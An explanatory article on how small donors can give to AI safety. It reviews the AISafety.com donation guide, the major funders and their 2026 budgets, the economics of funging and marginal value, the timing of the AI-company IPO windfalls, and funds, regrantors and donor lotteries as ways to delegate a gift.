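# Where small donors should give for AI safety: the AISafety.com donation guide and the advice behind it

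## The donation guide and the funders around it

AI safety is the research, policy work and advocacy that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, with human extinction as the worst case. A few wealthy people and foundations supply most of the charitable money in the field. A small donor, someone who gives up to a few thousand dollars a year, can give to a fund whose staff choose the recipients, or directly to a researcher or organisation. AISafety.com, a website for people who want to help with the problem, publishes a short guide to this choice. The guide sorts donors by how much money and time they have.

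### Who publishes the guide

AISafety.com is a directory of courses, events, jobs, funders, local groups and other resources. Its homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, gives its focus as "preventing human extinction from AI". The team launched the site in May 2024 because people who wanted to contribute kept telling them they had trouble finding the right resources, as they explained in *AISafety.com resources for AI Safety*. Two years later, Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026) counted eleven resource pages, including the donation guide, in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*.

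Søren Elverlin leads the project. He founded AI Safety Danmark in 2016, bought the AISafety.com domain a year later, and at first paid the site's costs himself. Bryce Robertson manages the site and Melissa Samworth designs it. According to the team's *About us* page, more than 30 volunteers help with individual projects, and the site now runs on about $100,000 a year, which covers one full-time salary, one part-time salary, and costs such as hosting. The money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaking body that the investor Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019.

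One of the field's larger funders pays the people who write the guide. The conflict of interest looks mild, because the guide does not recommend SFF for small gifts, and the team wrote at launch that they accept no donations. They have no obvious stake in which recipient a reader picks, though they assume the money should go to AI safety.

The guide's age is a bigger problem. It is dated 12 June 2025, and its text was the same in a May 2026 build of the site. Under a maintenance schedule Robertson posted, the team checks the guide's links every three months and reviews the whole guide every six months, so either the team found nothing worth changing or it fell behind schedule. The live page may have changed since. The advice below is for gifts of $1 to $1,000, the guide's lowest band, and the site covers larger gifts in separate bands.

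### What it advises for gifts of $1 to $1,000

The *Donation guide* says that AI safety is "funding-limited at the moment and every bit counts". That was easier to defend in June 2025 than it is now, because giving has grown since. The advice itself depends on time.

The AISafety.com donation guide advises donors with five minutes to an hour to delegate by giving to a fund. It names only the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), and the reason it gives is that experienced grantmakers "know of more good opportunities than they can fund". As an alternative, it suggests a donor lottery, a pool in which each donor's chance of directing the whole sum is proportional to their contribution.

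For donors with one to 50 hours to spend on the decision, the guide still lists the fund first. They can also back a specific project, let an acquaintance whose judgement they trust decide, or enter a lottery and do the research only if they win. The guide suggests finding projects on Manifund, a platform where people post proposals in public. Donors there can also give to a regrantor, who receives a budget and grants it to projects of their own choosing. One hour is enough to read a few proposals and 50 is more than a working week, but the guide gives no advice on where in that range a donor should stop delegating.

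The order is reversed for donors who make an ongoing commitment. The advice for them is to read up on the problem, get involved in the community, talk to researchers in the comments on LessWrong (a forum where many of them post their work), and then fund whoever they think is doing the best work. The ARM Fund comes last, as "a good fallback option".

For people who make AI safety a major focus, the text is almost identical, with the added suggestion that they might fund themselves, either as researchers or by using skills they already have. That is a slightly odd suggestion for a gift of this size. A thousand dollars buys some computing time or a few weeks of modest living costs, so the person's main contribution would be their labour.

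| Time available | Default | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes to 1 hour | A fund | Donor lottery |
| 1 to 50 hours | A fund or the donor's own choice | Trusted acquaintance, regrantor, lottery |
| Ongoing commitment | The donor's own choice | Trusted acquaintance, regrantor, lottery; a fund as fallback |
| Major focus | The donor's own choice, including self-funding | Trusted acquaintance, regrantor, lottery; a fund as fallback |

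The authors explain the shift by saying that donors who study first give their "cognition" along with their money, and may spot opportunities that big grantmakers, "who have less time per unit of money", might miss.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has much less time to spend on each dollar than a small donor can. It expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient's AI safety staff at the equivalent of 75 full-time people. At 2,000 working hours each, that comes to roughly $6,700 for every hour of staff time. A donor who spends ten hours on a $1,000 gift gives $100 for every hour.

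The donor won't necessarily choose better than a professional grantmaker, who has read hundreds of applications and can phone people who have worked with the applicant. A newcomer may spend the first ten hours learning the vocabulary. At a wage of $30 an hour, 50 hours of the donor's time are worth $1,500, which is more than the largest gift in the band, so that much research is hard to justify financially for a single gift. It makes more sense for someone who will give every year and can reuse what they learn, or who wants to understand the field anyway.

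Small donors' most plausible advantage over major grantmakers is local knowledge. *How can I provide significant financial support to AI alignment?*, an article on the sister site AISafety.info, argues that major grantmakers cover small grants less well because their time is scarce, so a donor who already knows of a good project saves them work. That gap has since narrowed. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, began making grants at scale in 2026, and by 1 November it had made 1,181 "rapid grants" worth about $3.5 million, or around $3,000 each. Manifund reports that applicants fill in a 15-minute form and wait five days on average. Small donors' advantage is strongest with people who would never apply, or whose value doesn't show in a short form.

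Parts of the guide are out of date. It recommends GiveWiki and the Nonlinear Network as further platforms for finding projects, but AISafety.com's own *Funding* list, updated on 19 March 2026, marks GiveWiki as "no longer active" and dates the Nonlinear Network's last round to 2024.

### Who supplies the money

Much of the older advice on giving to AI safety refers to Coefficient Giving by its former name, Open Philanthropy. The organisation began as a giving vehicle for Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna launched in 2011. It changed its name in November 2025. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, it did so because it had started to work with other donors and wanted to distinguish itself from Good Ventures. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.) Moskovitz and Tuna still provide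 most of Coefficient's money.

The table lists eight of the thirteen funders in Manifund's tally of 1 November 2026. The last column matters most to a small donor, since most of the well-known funders do not want a $1,000 gift.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Donors it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Over $250,000 a year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | None |
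| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Over $100,000 for its private funds |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Not seeking donations |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | No stated policy |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Those with a real chance of giving $50,000 in a round |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | The public |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | The public |

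The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview advises major donors, Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and Lightcone Commons is a new scheme in which several funders share one pool of applications and evaluators. The last row combines two funds. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants from 2017 until August 2026, when its parent organisation, EA Funds, closed it and opened the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) in its place. The ARM Fund, which split off from the LTFF in 2023, is the only fund the donation guide names, but it has no row here. Manifund notes that the ARM Fund has announced no grants on its website.

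Many of these figures are best guesses, and some have changed a lot within months. The July 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's total for the year at about $350 million by doubling the six-month rise in the running total on Longview's website, from $89 million to $266 million. The November figure of $200 million was based on a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. SFF had announced $20 million to $40 million for 2026 and then recommended $63 million in its main round alone.

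Some money also appears twice. Coefficient gives to BlueDot, which then makes its own grants, and part of what remained in the LTFF went to Lightcone Commons and TAIF. Other money is missing, because Coefficient's public database leaves out some very large grants, including one of $160 million that it announced in July 2026.

The funders in these rows are also less independent than they look. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient, provided $29 million, nearly half, of SFF's main round in 2026 and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Tallinn financed the rest of the SFF round and pledged $10 million to Lightcone Commons. If either of them changed his mind about AI safety, several of these funders would have less to give.

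The thirteen funders together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from roughly $570 million in 2025, though the 2025 total is missing figures for two of them. In July the compiler observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. There was little sign yet of large sums from people newly worried about AI.

A gift of $1,000 is less than a millionth of that total. Coefficient expects to give away $1,000 every 32 seconds, on average, in 2026. The gift is also 1/4,000 of what TAIF expects to give out and a third of BlueDot's average rapid grant.

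### What the next dollar does

A donor's share of the total is a poor guide to what the gift achieves, because even a very small share can pay for something worthwhile that nobody else would have funded, and a large share can go to something that would have happened anyway. Donors and grantmakers in this field use a few terms to distinguish these cases, and a made-up example shows how the terms relate.

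A *marginal donation* is the next dollar a recipient gets, judged by what it adds to the money already there. Suppose a volunteer who runs an introductory course on AI safety has raised $9,000, enough to teach 60 students. Another $1,000 would pay a tutor for ten more, although the course has so far taught fewer than seven students for each $1,000. If every interested student already had a place, the next $1,000 might instead buy a nicer room and teach nobody. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* is referring to this next dollar when it says there are good opportunities "at current margins". A recipient's past record is only evidence of what that dollar would add.

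A gift's *counterfactual impact* is whatever would not have happened without it. If no one else would have paid the tutor, the donor can take credit for teaching ten students. If a fund would have paid the following week, the students would have had their course anyway, and the donor's impact is whatever the fund does with the $1,000 it keeps.

What the fund does with it depends on its *funding bar*, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will still make a grant. Suppose the fund's budget runs out at projects that teach eight students per $1,000. An extra $1,000 given to the fund then pays for the next project in the queue and teaches about eight. The volunteer's course is above the bar at ten students per $1,000, so a donor who funds it directly when the fund hasn't found it teaches more students than the fund would have with the same money. A donor who funds a course below the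 bar, at five students per $1,000, teaches fewer than the fund would have, even though the course would not have run without the donation.

This makes the guide's reasoning more precise. Choosing a recipient oneself is better than giving to a fund when the project is good enough to support and the fund has overlooked or misjudged it. A rejection by the big funders is therefore weak evidence in a project's favour, because they usually reject projects for not being good enough.

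Real grantmakers have no measure as simple as students taught, so they set their bars partly by judgement, but a funding round shows roughly where a bar falls. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed under Manifund, gave away $1 million from a single donor. It received 581 applications, screened out 143, and funded 33 of them at an average of about $30,000 each, according to Manifund. Reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Another $30,000 would have funded about one more project, and $1,000 about a thirtieth of one. Some of the 58 may have since found money elsewhere, so a donor who wants to back one should first ask whether it still needs funding.

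## Does a small donation add anything?

The main objection to small gifts in AI safety is that a project that needs money today may soon get it from someone else. The largest funders pay staff to look for good projects and can afford nearly all of the ones they like, so a donor who gives $1,000 may mostly be saving one of them $1,000, which that funder can then spend elsewhere. People in the field call this *funging*. The donation guide's claims that AI safety is "funding-limited" and that "every bit counts" depend on how often this happens and on what the funder does with the money it saves.

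### What happens to the displaced money

Suppose a large funder reacts to a gift by cutting its own grant to the same recipient by a share *f* of the gift. The recipient is better off by only 1 − *f* of each dollar, and the funder has *f* left over for the next grant on its list. Write *v* for the good the recipient does with an extra dollar, and *m* for the good the funder's marginal grant does per dollar. Each dollar of the gift is then worth

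(1 − *f*) × *v* + *f* × *m*

The volunteer's course from the earlier example would teach ten students with its next $1,000, and the fund's next grant would teach eight. Suppose the fund already supports the course and cuts its support by 70% of the gift. The donor's $1,000 then pays to teach 3 students on the course and 5.6 elsewhere, or 8.6 in all. If the fund cuts its support by the full $1,000, the total is eight. On these numbers, funging reduces the gift's value by at most a fifth, a much milder problem than the objection suggests. If the course were a poor one that taught five students per $1,000, the same 70% cut would raise the gift's value from five students to 7.1, because the fund, which judges better than the donor, would decide where most of the money goes.

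All of this assumes that the fund spends what it saves. If it already has more money than its staff can give away, the savings go unspent, and *m* is zero until the fund uses them.

| Share displaced (*f*) | Students per $1,000 if the fund spends its savings | Students per $1,000 if the savings sit idle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 9.4 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 8.6 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 |

Coefficient Giving may be closer to the right-hand column than a donor would like. Its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they had closed a call for proposals to free up people for strategy work and recruiting founders, though they would rather have had enough capacity to keep the call open too. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world do the job. Still, "idle" is probably too strong, because Coefficient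 can spend money in ways that take little staff time. In 2025, for example, it gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which makes the rapid grants. Money left over this year will also be available next year, though it may buy less by then.

A $1,000 gift is subject to funging even if it seems too small for a funder to notice. Suppose a funder rounds a charity's other income to the nearest $50,000 and then covers the rest of the budget. About one gift in fifty will raise the rounded figure by $50,000, and the funder will then give $50,000 less, so the charity still loses an average of $1,000 per gift.

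A donation may also add little if the recipient has no immediate use for it. AI safety organisations spend much of their money on salaries. One that has already hired everyone it wants, or everyone its managers can supervise, may put the extra $1,000 into reserves, and next year's donors will then give it less. The usual reply is that an organisation can nearly always do a little more with a little more money, and that returns across the whole field fall gradually. That is a reasonable view of the field, but it is risky to assume it holds for any single charity, so a donor can ask the charity what the next $1,000 would pay for.

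### Where small donors have an advantage

A donor can avoid most of this by giving where no large funder has money to withdraw, so that *f* is close to zero. Trevor Levin, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy but was writing personally, argued for this in *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* in December 2024. Levin denied that small gifts merely replace money that large funders would have given, and named four kinds of work where individual donors can do something the big funders can't. Several senior colleagues had argued with Levin about this. The funders have changed a lot since then, and the argument now holds better for some of the four than for others.

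Some work loses value when one large funder pays for most of it. An organisation that evaluates AI companies needs to be visibly independent of them, which will become harder as people who own shares in those companies become the field's donors. According to Manifund, Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures will by default keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in, and will donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that no financial interest affects their AI policy grants. Small donors can help with independence only in large numbers. If one funder covers $800,000 of a $1 million budget, 300 gifts of $1,000 must replace part of that money to bring the funder's share down to half.

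The case for small donors funding small or urgent work, such as a one-off event or a career change, was perhaps the easiest to make in 2024, and it has weakened most. Coefficient handed its career-transition programme to BlueDot in September 2026, and BlueDot takes 12 days on average to decide on those grants. SFF lets about 40 people approve fast "speculation grants" from a combined budget of around $20 million, up from $4 million when that programme began. Other funders are slower. Lightcone Commons closed applications for its first round on 23 August and had published no results by 1 November, and TAIF warns applicants that it is taking longer than its stated six to eight weeks. An individual donor can still act faster than all of these funders, for example by paying for a train ticket the next day.

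US law limits what one person can give a candidate for federal office to $7,000 across the primary and general elections. A donor with $1,000 can therefore give a seventh of what a billionaire can, a far better ratio than anywhere else in this field. The cap does not cover gifts to advocacy groups such as Public First Action, which has received $40 million this year from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In December 2024 Levin suggested saving political money for later opportunities because an election had just passed, and the same applies after the November 2026 midterms.

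That leaves areas the large funders have decided not to support. In the winter of 2024–25, Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety, and it had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. Organisations doing that work had access to perhaps a quarter of the available money and faced a funding bar roughly 1.5 to 3 times as high. These were rough guesses. On those figures, if the main funder's marginal grant teaches eight students per $1,000, the best unfunded project in an area it has left would teach 12 to 24 for the same amount, and a donation to that project would not displace a grant.

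Funding is still about as concentrated as it was. Coefficient's expected $1 billion is 54% of what the thirteen funders in Manifund's tally expect to give in 2026. But far more money is now available outside Coefficient. SFF has nearly doubled its giving, and newer funders have their own priorities. One of them, the Astralis Foundation, aims to raise about $100 million this year and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. The extra bar for funding work that Coefficient avoids is probably lower than it was two years ago.

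Public campaigning looks like an exception. Gates (2026) complains in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field, and says more money would be useful within weeks. Gates founded such a group, and the organisations in the roundup mostly wrote their own entries, so donors should expect some advocacy. But SFF's conduct supports the claim. Manifund notes that the company running SFF's grant process held back some applications its own evaluators had recommended, and that it doesn't want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Some of those groups may deserve their difficulty in raising money, but donors who disagree with SFF about which ones have a chance to add something by funding groups they think it wrongly passed over.

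### Before or after the AI fortunes arrive

The value of a gift also depends on when the donor makes it. Jeff Kaufman, who usually gives half his income, was considering using savings to give more when he wrote *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). Many of Anthropic's staff share his outlook on charity, and he thought a stock-market listing could soon make them rich. Suppose other people will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. He could split the money evenly between the two years or give it all now. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's funding this year but only 1% next year.

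Kaufman warned that Anthropic might fail or take years to list, or that its employees might want to fund other things. Kaufman was working from a suggested valuation of $300 billion and a prediction market with a median listing date of June 2027. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separated the resulting charitable money into three parts. The values below use share prices between $83 and $95, so they are only roughly comparable.

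| Source | Approximate value | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges, plus the company's match | $23 billion plus $53 billion | Most employees must wait up to 180 days |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Founders must wait up to a year for some shares |

The founders' pledge is not legally binding. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction and have no deadline for passing the money on to charities. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. A donor deciding this December is therefore still acting before nearly all of this money reaches charities.

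Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy, a range the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* repeats. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects roughly $40 billion a year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) says that projection depends on both OpenAI and Anthropic going public. Both estimates cover all causes, not just AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that philanthropists had spent less than $5 billion in total on AI safety by mid-2026, and suggests that the field could receive that much every year if Ransohoff is right.

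In a simple model where each doubling of the field's budget does the same amount of good, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total budget. In Kaufman's example, a dollar given this year would then do roughly nine times as much good as one given next year. For the field as a whole, going from 2026's $1.85 billion to $5 billion a year would cut the value of the next dollar to 37% of what it is now. That is a much smaller drop than Kaufman's, but few investments would grow enough to make up for it. Coefficient has already made a similar adjustment in global health, lowering its funding bar from about 2,000 times the value of a dollar, on its own scale, to about 1,000 as it spends more (linked in Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026, *Giving Tuesday*).

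The windfall could also shrink before anyone spends it. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) for Funding Strategy Week, a November discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude, and would have guessed higher. Chen also suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI, in which case a crash would hurt the field's current and future funders at the same time.

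This is a reason to hold some money back, since a dollar would do more good after a crash. In the model above, an 80% fall from $5 billion would leave the field with $1 billion a year, and the next dollar would then do 1.85 times as much good as a dollar does today. But if the chance of a crash is 10%, a dollar saved is worth on average only about half as much as a dollar given now. Waiting would be better only if the chance were above 43%. The model leaves out investment returns and assumes that the donor's savings survive the crash. One of Chen's commenters had heard from Anthropic employees that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy. Another suggested that money for AI safety might be worth much less in that case, presumably because the danger would be further off.

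People who favour saving can point to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading backer of effective altruism and was later sentenced to 25 years for fraud. In the comments on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, one reader argued that the movement might have saved much of the FTX money if it had listened to an older argument that the present is probably not the most important time in history, so donors should save for the time that is. Most people who give to AI safety would reject that premise, because they think the next few years may be decisive. Levin was also saving, but for a more practical reason. He hoped to make one gift of $10,000 or more when something excellent came up that no large funder could pay for in time. Saving that much at $1,000 a year takes a decade, though a donor lottery offers a chance to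 direct such a sum immediately.

### Whether money is still the scarce thing

By May 2026 the argument for giving early no longer rested only on Kaufman's arithmetic. A researcher who enters the field now can be training others in two years, and an organisation needs years to earn the trust of officials and journalists. New large funders will at first choose among existing organisations, so whoever pays for new projects in 2026 helps decide what those funders can scale up in 2028. This is a good argument for backing people and projects at an early stage, and TAIF makes the same case for itself. It is a much weaker argument for giving to an established organisation that Coefficient already supports.

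The opposing view is that the field is short of founders, organisations and grantmakers, and that more money will not help much until it has more of them. The money Ransohoff estimates would pay for about 100 organisations the size of GiveWell, the charity evaluator, and Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns that it will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) advertises for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", with first grants of $200,000 to $2 million and later grants that can exceed $200 million.

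The two sides disagree less than they appear to. If founders are scarce, a gift that helps someone become one is worth more, and it is worth most before the large sums arrive. But the shortage of founders does undermine the guide's unqualified claim that AI safety is funding-limited. That is probably no longer true of a well-known research organisation that Coefficient wants to expand, though it is still true of many small projects, as the grantmaking.ai round showed.

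The shortage of grantmakers has also left gaps between these extremes. In *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a Coefficient grantmaker wrote that a colleague with expertise in theory and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, had funded dozens of capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. The grantmaker thought Coefficient was probably neglecting other areas of similar size, with "some real gems" in them, because it lacked staff. Finding the gems takes technical knowledge, so this is encouraging mainly for donors who work in or near the field.

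### Working on the problem, or giving to something else

Some people who worry about AI think a small donor has better things to offer than money. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) put switching to full-time work on the problem first and recommended public pressure for the many people who can't, because large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet treat it as a priority when they deal with politicians. At $30 an hour, $1,000 is about 33 hours' pay, or less than 2% of a working year, so anyone who could do useful work in the field full time would almost certainly contribute more that way. But few people have to choose between donating and helping in other ways. Someone who writes to a legislator can still give $1,000, though a person who changes career may have nothing to spare for a while.

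A donor could give the same $1,000 to other causes. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum voted on how to share out a small pot of donations, and *donation election 2025 winners* (2025) lists two animal welfare recipients and the Against Malaria Foundation as winners. Only 314 people voted, and 44 gave about $15,000 between them, so the result is weak evidence about where money does the most good. But it shows that people familiar with the case for AI safety can still prefer to give elsewhere.

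Levin argued that donors who already think AI risk is the most pressing problem should not split their giving between causes. Society should spread its spending across problems because returns fall as spending on any one of them grows, but one person's giving is far too small to lower those returns. It makes more sense for an individual to learn one field well and give there. A donor who also wants to support global health, to hedge or to keep up morale, can work out the smallest gift that would satisfy that wish and put the rest into AI safety. Levin's argument does not show which cause to pick, and someone who finds malaria more convincing could use it to justify giving the whole $1,000 to bed nets.

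## Giving through funds, regrantors and donor lotteries

A donor who delegates gives up the choice of recipient and gets someone else's time and knowledge in return. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), it gave three reasons to delegate: a fund hears about more projects than an individual does, its staff have more expertise, and each grant costs it less to make.

Hearing about more projects is probably the best of these reasons. Individuals mostly come across organisations with communications staff and good connections, and these tend to need extra money least. The saving on costs is also large relative to a small gift. Ten hours of checking at $30 an hour is 30% of a $1,000 gift, but less than 1% of a $50,000 grant. EA Funds was asking for money when it made this case, though it conceded that some well-connected donors may find better opportunities than a fund would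 recommend.

Levin's *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* lists the advantages of giving directly. Direct donors can support political candidates and 501(c)(4) groups, which some funds can't do. These groups are US nonprofits that may lobby without limit, but donations to them aren't tax-deductible. Direct donors can also move quickly and use their own judgement, which saves overworked grantmakers an evaluation. A few recipients may not want a particular fund's money for reputational reasons. Levin also notes that giving to a fund takes very little time, fits a regular schedule and may have tax advantages.

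Outside political giving, most of the advantages of giving directly depend on knowing people in the field. Someone with $1,000 and no contacts will usually do better giving through a good fund. It has become harder to judge which funds are good since August, when the best-known fund for small AI safety grants closed.

### What happened to the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. In 2024 it published a list of nine applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected, to show donors what more money would buy. It fictionalised the details to protect applicants. The smallest grant on the list was $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. The largest was $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave.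 Others included $25,000 for a lawyer to finish a book on international AI governance and $50,000 for a year of community building in Southeast Asia. The median was $50,000, so a $1,000 gift would have paid for a fiftieth of a typical marginal grant.

Two of the nine grants were for biosecurity, and they made up about a quarter of the money. The list was illustrative, so the real share may have been different, but it shows a drawback of pooling. Donors with different priorities all fund the same grants, so someone who cared only about AI was helping to pay for DNA screening standards.

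Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. The fund then tried to become more independent by relying more on small donors. As a transitional measure, Open Philanthropy matched small donors' gifts two to one, up to $3.5 million. Small gifts had a clear use during this period because the managers didn't know how much money they would have and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above their funding bar.

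Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, explained its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other funders now make many small grants, and the fund's managers had other work they thought more valuable. The fund also had friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. Many of the grants Parikh found most exciting went to individuals, companies or work close to policy, which created legal or reputational risks for the charity, and he had started to rule things out for that reason.

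About $3.7 million was left. The managers assigned roughly $2.8 million to existing applicants and other projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and roughly $0.9 million to TAIF. They did not hand over the fund's name, because Parikh thought its record belonged to the people who had run it and a new team should earn its own.

### Two successors

TAIF keeps the LTFF's open applications and its interest in people who are just starting out. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full time and is hiring an associate. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The fund supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI. A first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens, and 25 donors giving $1,000 each could fund that grant.

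The fund began with about $1 million and EA Funds believes it could use several times that, so a small gift is unlikely to go unused for lack of projects, though it is much less certain to be spent well. EA Funds expects most of the grants to achieve little or nothing and a few big successes to justify the rest, so even a good fund could look disappointing for years. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page lists TAIF as a programme donors can support, but Giving What We Can has not evaluated the fund and so does not recommend it.

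EA Funds asked donors to judge TAIF by its quarterly reports rather than its launch announcement. It promised the first report before the end of 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December. TAIF will also list its public grants in a database and include grants that need privacy only in its reported totals. A donor loses very little by waiting a few weeks for the first report, unless they need a tax deduction for this year.

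The ARM Fund is the closer successor to the LTFF in staffing. Parikh is its managing director, and some of the other former managers plan to keep making grants part time, through it or through Lightcone Commons. This reflects a disagreement with TAIF about who makes a good grantmaker. Parikh thinks full-time grantmakers spend too little time on research or on building organisations, which makes it hard for them to back good ideas that others overlook. The LTFF therefore relied on people who did such work for most of the week. TAIF is betting that full-time staff will be quicker and more reliable, which matters a great deal to applicants waiting to hear whether they can pay the rent. TAIF could be right about this even if Parikh is right about who is better at spotting overlooked ideas.

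ARM Fund promises on its *AI Risk Mitigation Fund* page to pass on all of each gift, minus payment processing charges, to technical research, policy work and training for new researchers. It raises money for its own costs separately, and US donors can deduct their gifts.

The ARM Fund's public reporting is poor. In a copy of its website, *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*, the fund promises detailed grant announcements "soon" and displays grants the team made for the LTFF. It is also hard to tell who works there besides Parikh. A copy of the team page lists one member as working at ARC Evals, which changed its name in 2023. On the donation page, the fund still tells donors that their gifts will free up LTFF money for other work. Donors can join a quarterly mailing list that covers the fund's grants, so they may learn more than the public does, but only after giving.

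The guide's recommendation of the ARM Fund therefore rests on trust in a few experienced people. That isn't unreasonable, because the LTFF backed many researchers early on and some of the same people still choose the grants. But TAIF is the better choice for a donor who wants to see where the money went, if its first report is good.

Longview Philanthropy is less useful to small donors than its size suggests, because its Frontier AI Fund is private. The fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, and Longview offers its report on those grants to people looking to give more than $100,000. Small donors can give to Longview's public Emerging Challenges Fund, which Levin recommended in 2024 and which, as its name suggests, is not only for AI. One of Levin's readers also suggested an AI safety fund run by Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform, which may suit donors who can't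 use a US tax deduction.

### Backing one person's judgement

A regrantor decides alone, so donors can more easily see whom they are trusting. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 22 regrantors, who have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. In the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, they made 146 grants and spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget.

The average grant was about $14,000, but sizes varied widely. Five regrantors gave a combined $365,000, or 18% of the cycle's money, to Forethought, which studies how to manage a transition to superintelligent AI. Another 17 grants were for less than $1,000 each. Ryan Kidd gave $502 for someone to travel from China to a conference on controlling AI, and $900 for a student to present research at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. An extra $1,000 could let a regrantor like Kidd fund another whole grant of this size.

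Some regrantors also fund projects well outside AI safety. Four of them put a combined $1,150 into a pilot experiment on reducing the need for sleep, and Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, gave $400 to a project against the culling of male chicks. A donor can check a regrantor's past grants in ten minutes and ask how much of the budget is unspent. If a regrantor already has $50,000 they haven't found a use for, another $1,000 will sit unused for a while.

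Manifund reports its grants more openly than the other routes here. It publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient and the amount, often with the regrantor's reasons. Those reasons show that many of these people know each other well. Ethan Perez gave Forethought $100,000 and wrote that its work had greatly influenced Perez's own research. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and disclosed that Mangla's employer was working with Lightcone on new projects.

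Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Manifund's grants partly support his claim. But a grantmaker who knew nobody in AI safety would have trouble telling good research from bad, so some personal ties come with the expertise. Disclosing those ties lets donors decide whether a grant looks like a favour, though it doesn't remove the bias.

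Jacobin also reports that Manifund has hired Caroline Ellison to its administrative staff, "against considerable uproar". Ellison ran Alameda Research, the trading firm tied to FTX, and pleaded guilty to fraud. A donor who is uneasy about this can ask Manifund who controls payments.

Regranting quickly also has risks. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, wondered whether the field was back in a period of "freewheeling regranting" like 2022, when FTX's charitable arm gave many individuals budgets to regrant, and asked which grants from that time had done the most harm. Chen replied to a related comment that AI safety needed a kind of court to settle allegations about people in the community. No such body exists, and a regrantor who decides alone may not have heard allegations that a committee member would have.

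The Nonlinear Network, where donors could sort projects by experts' votes, is no longer much help, and neither is GiveWiki.

### How Lightcone Commons divides the money

Lightcone Commons tries to keep the advantages of a large fund without making every donor accept the same grants. It is for people who give away at least $100,000 a year. Small donors can't use it directly, but some of their money reaches it through the LTFF and the ARM Fund, which each planned to put about $2 million into the first round.

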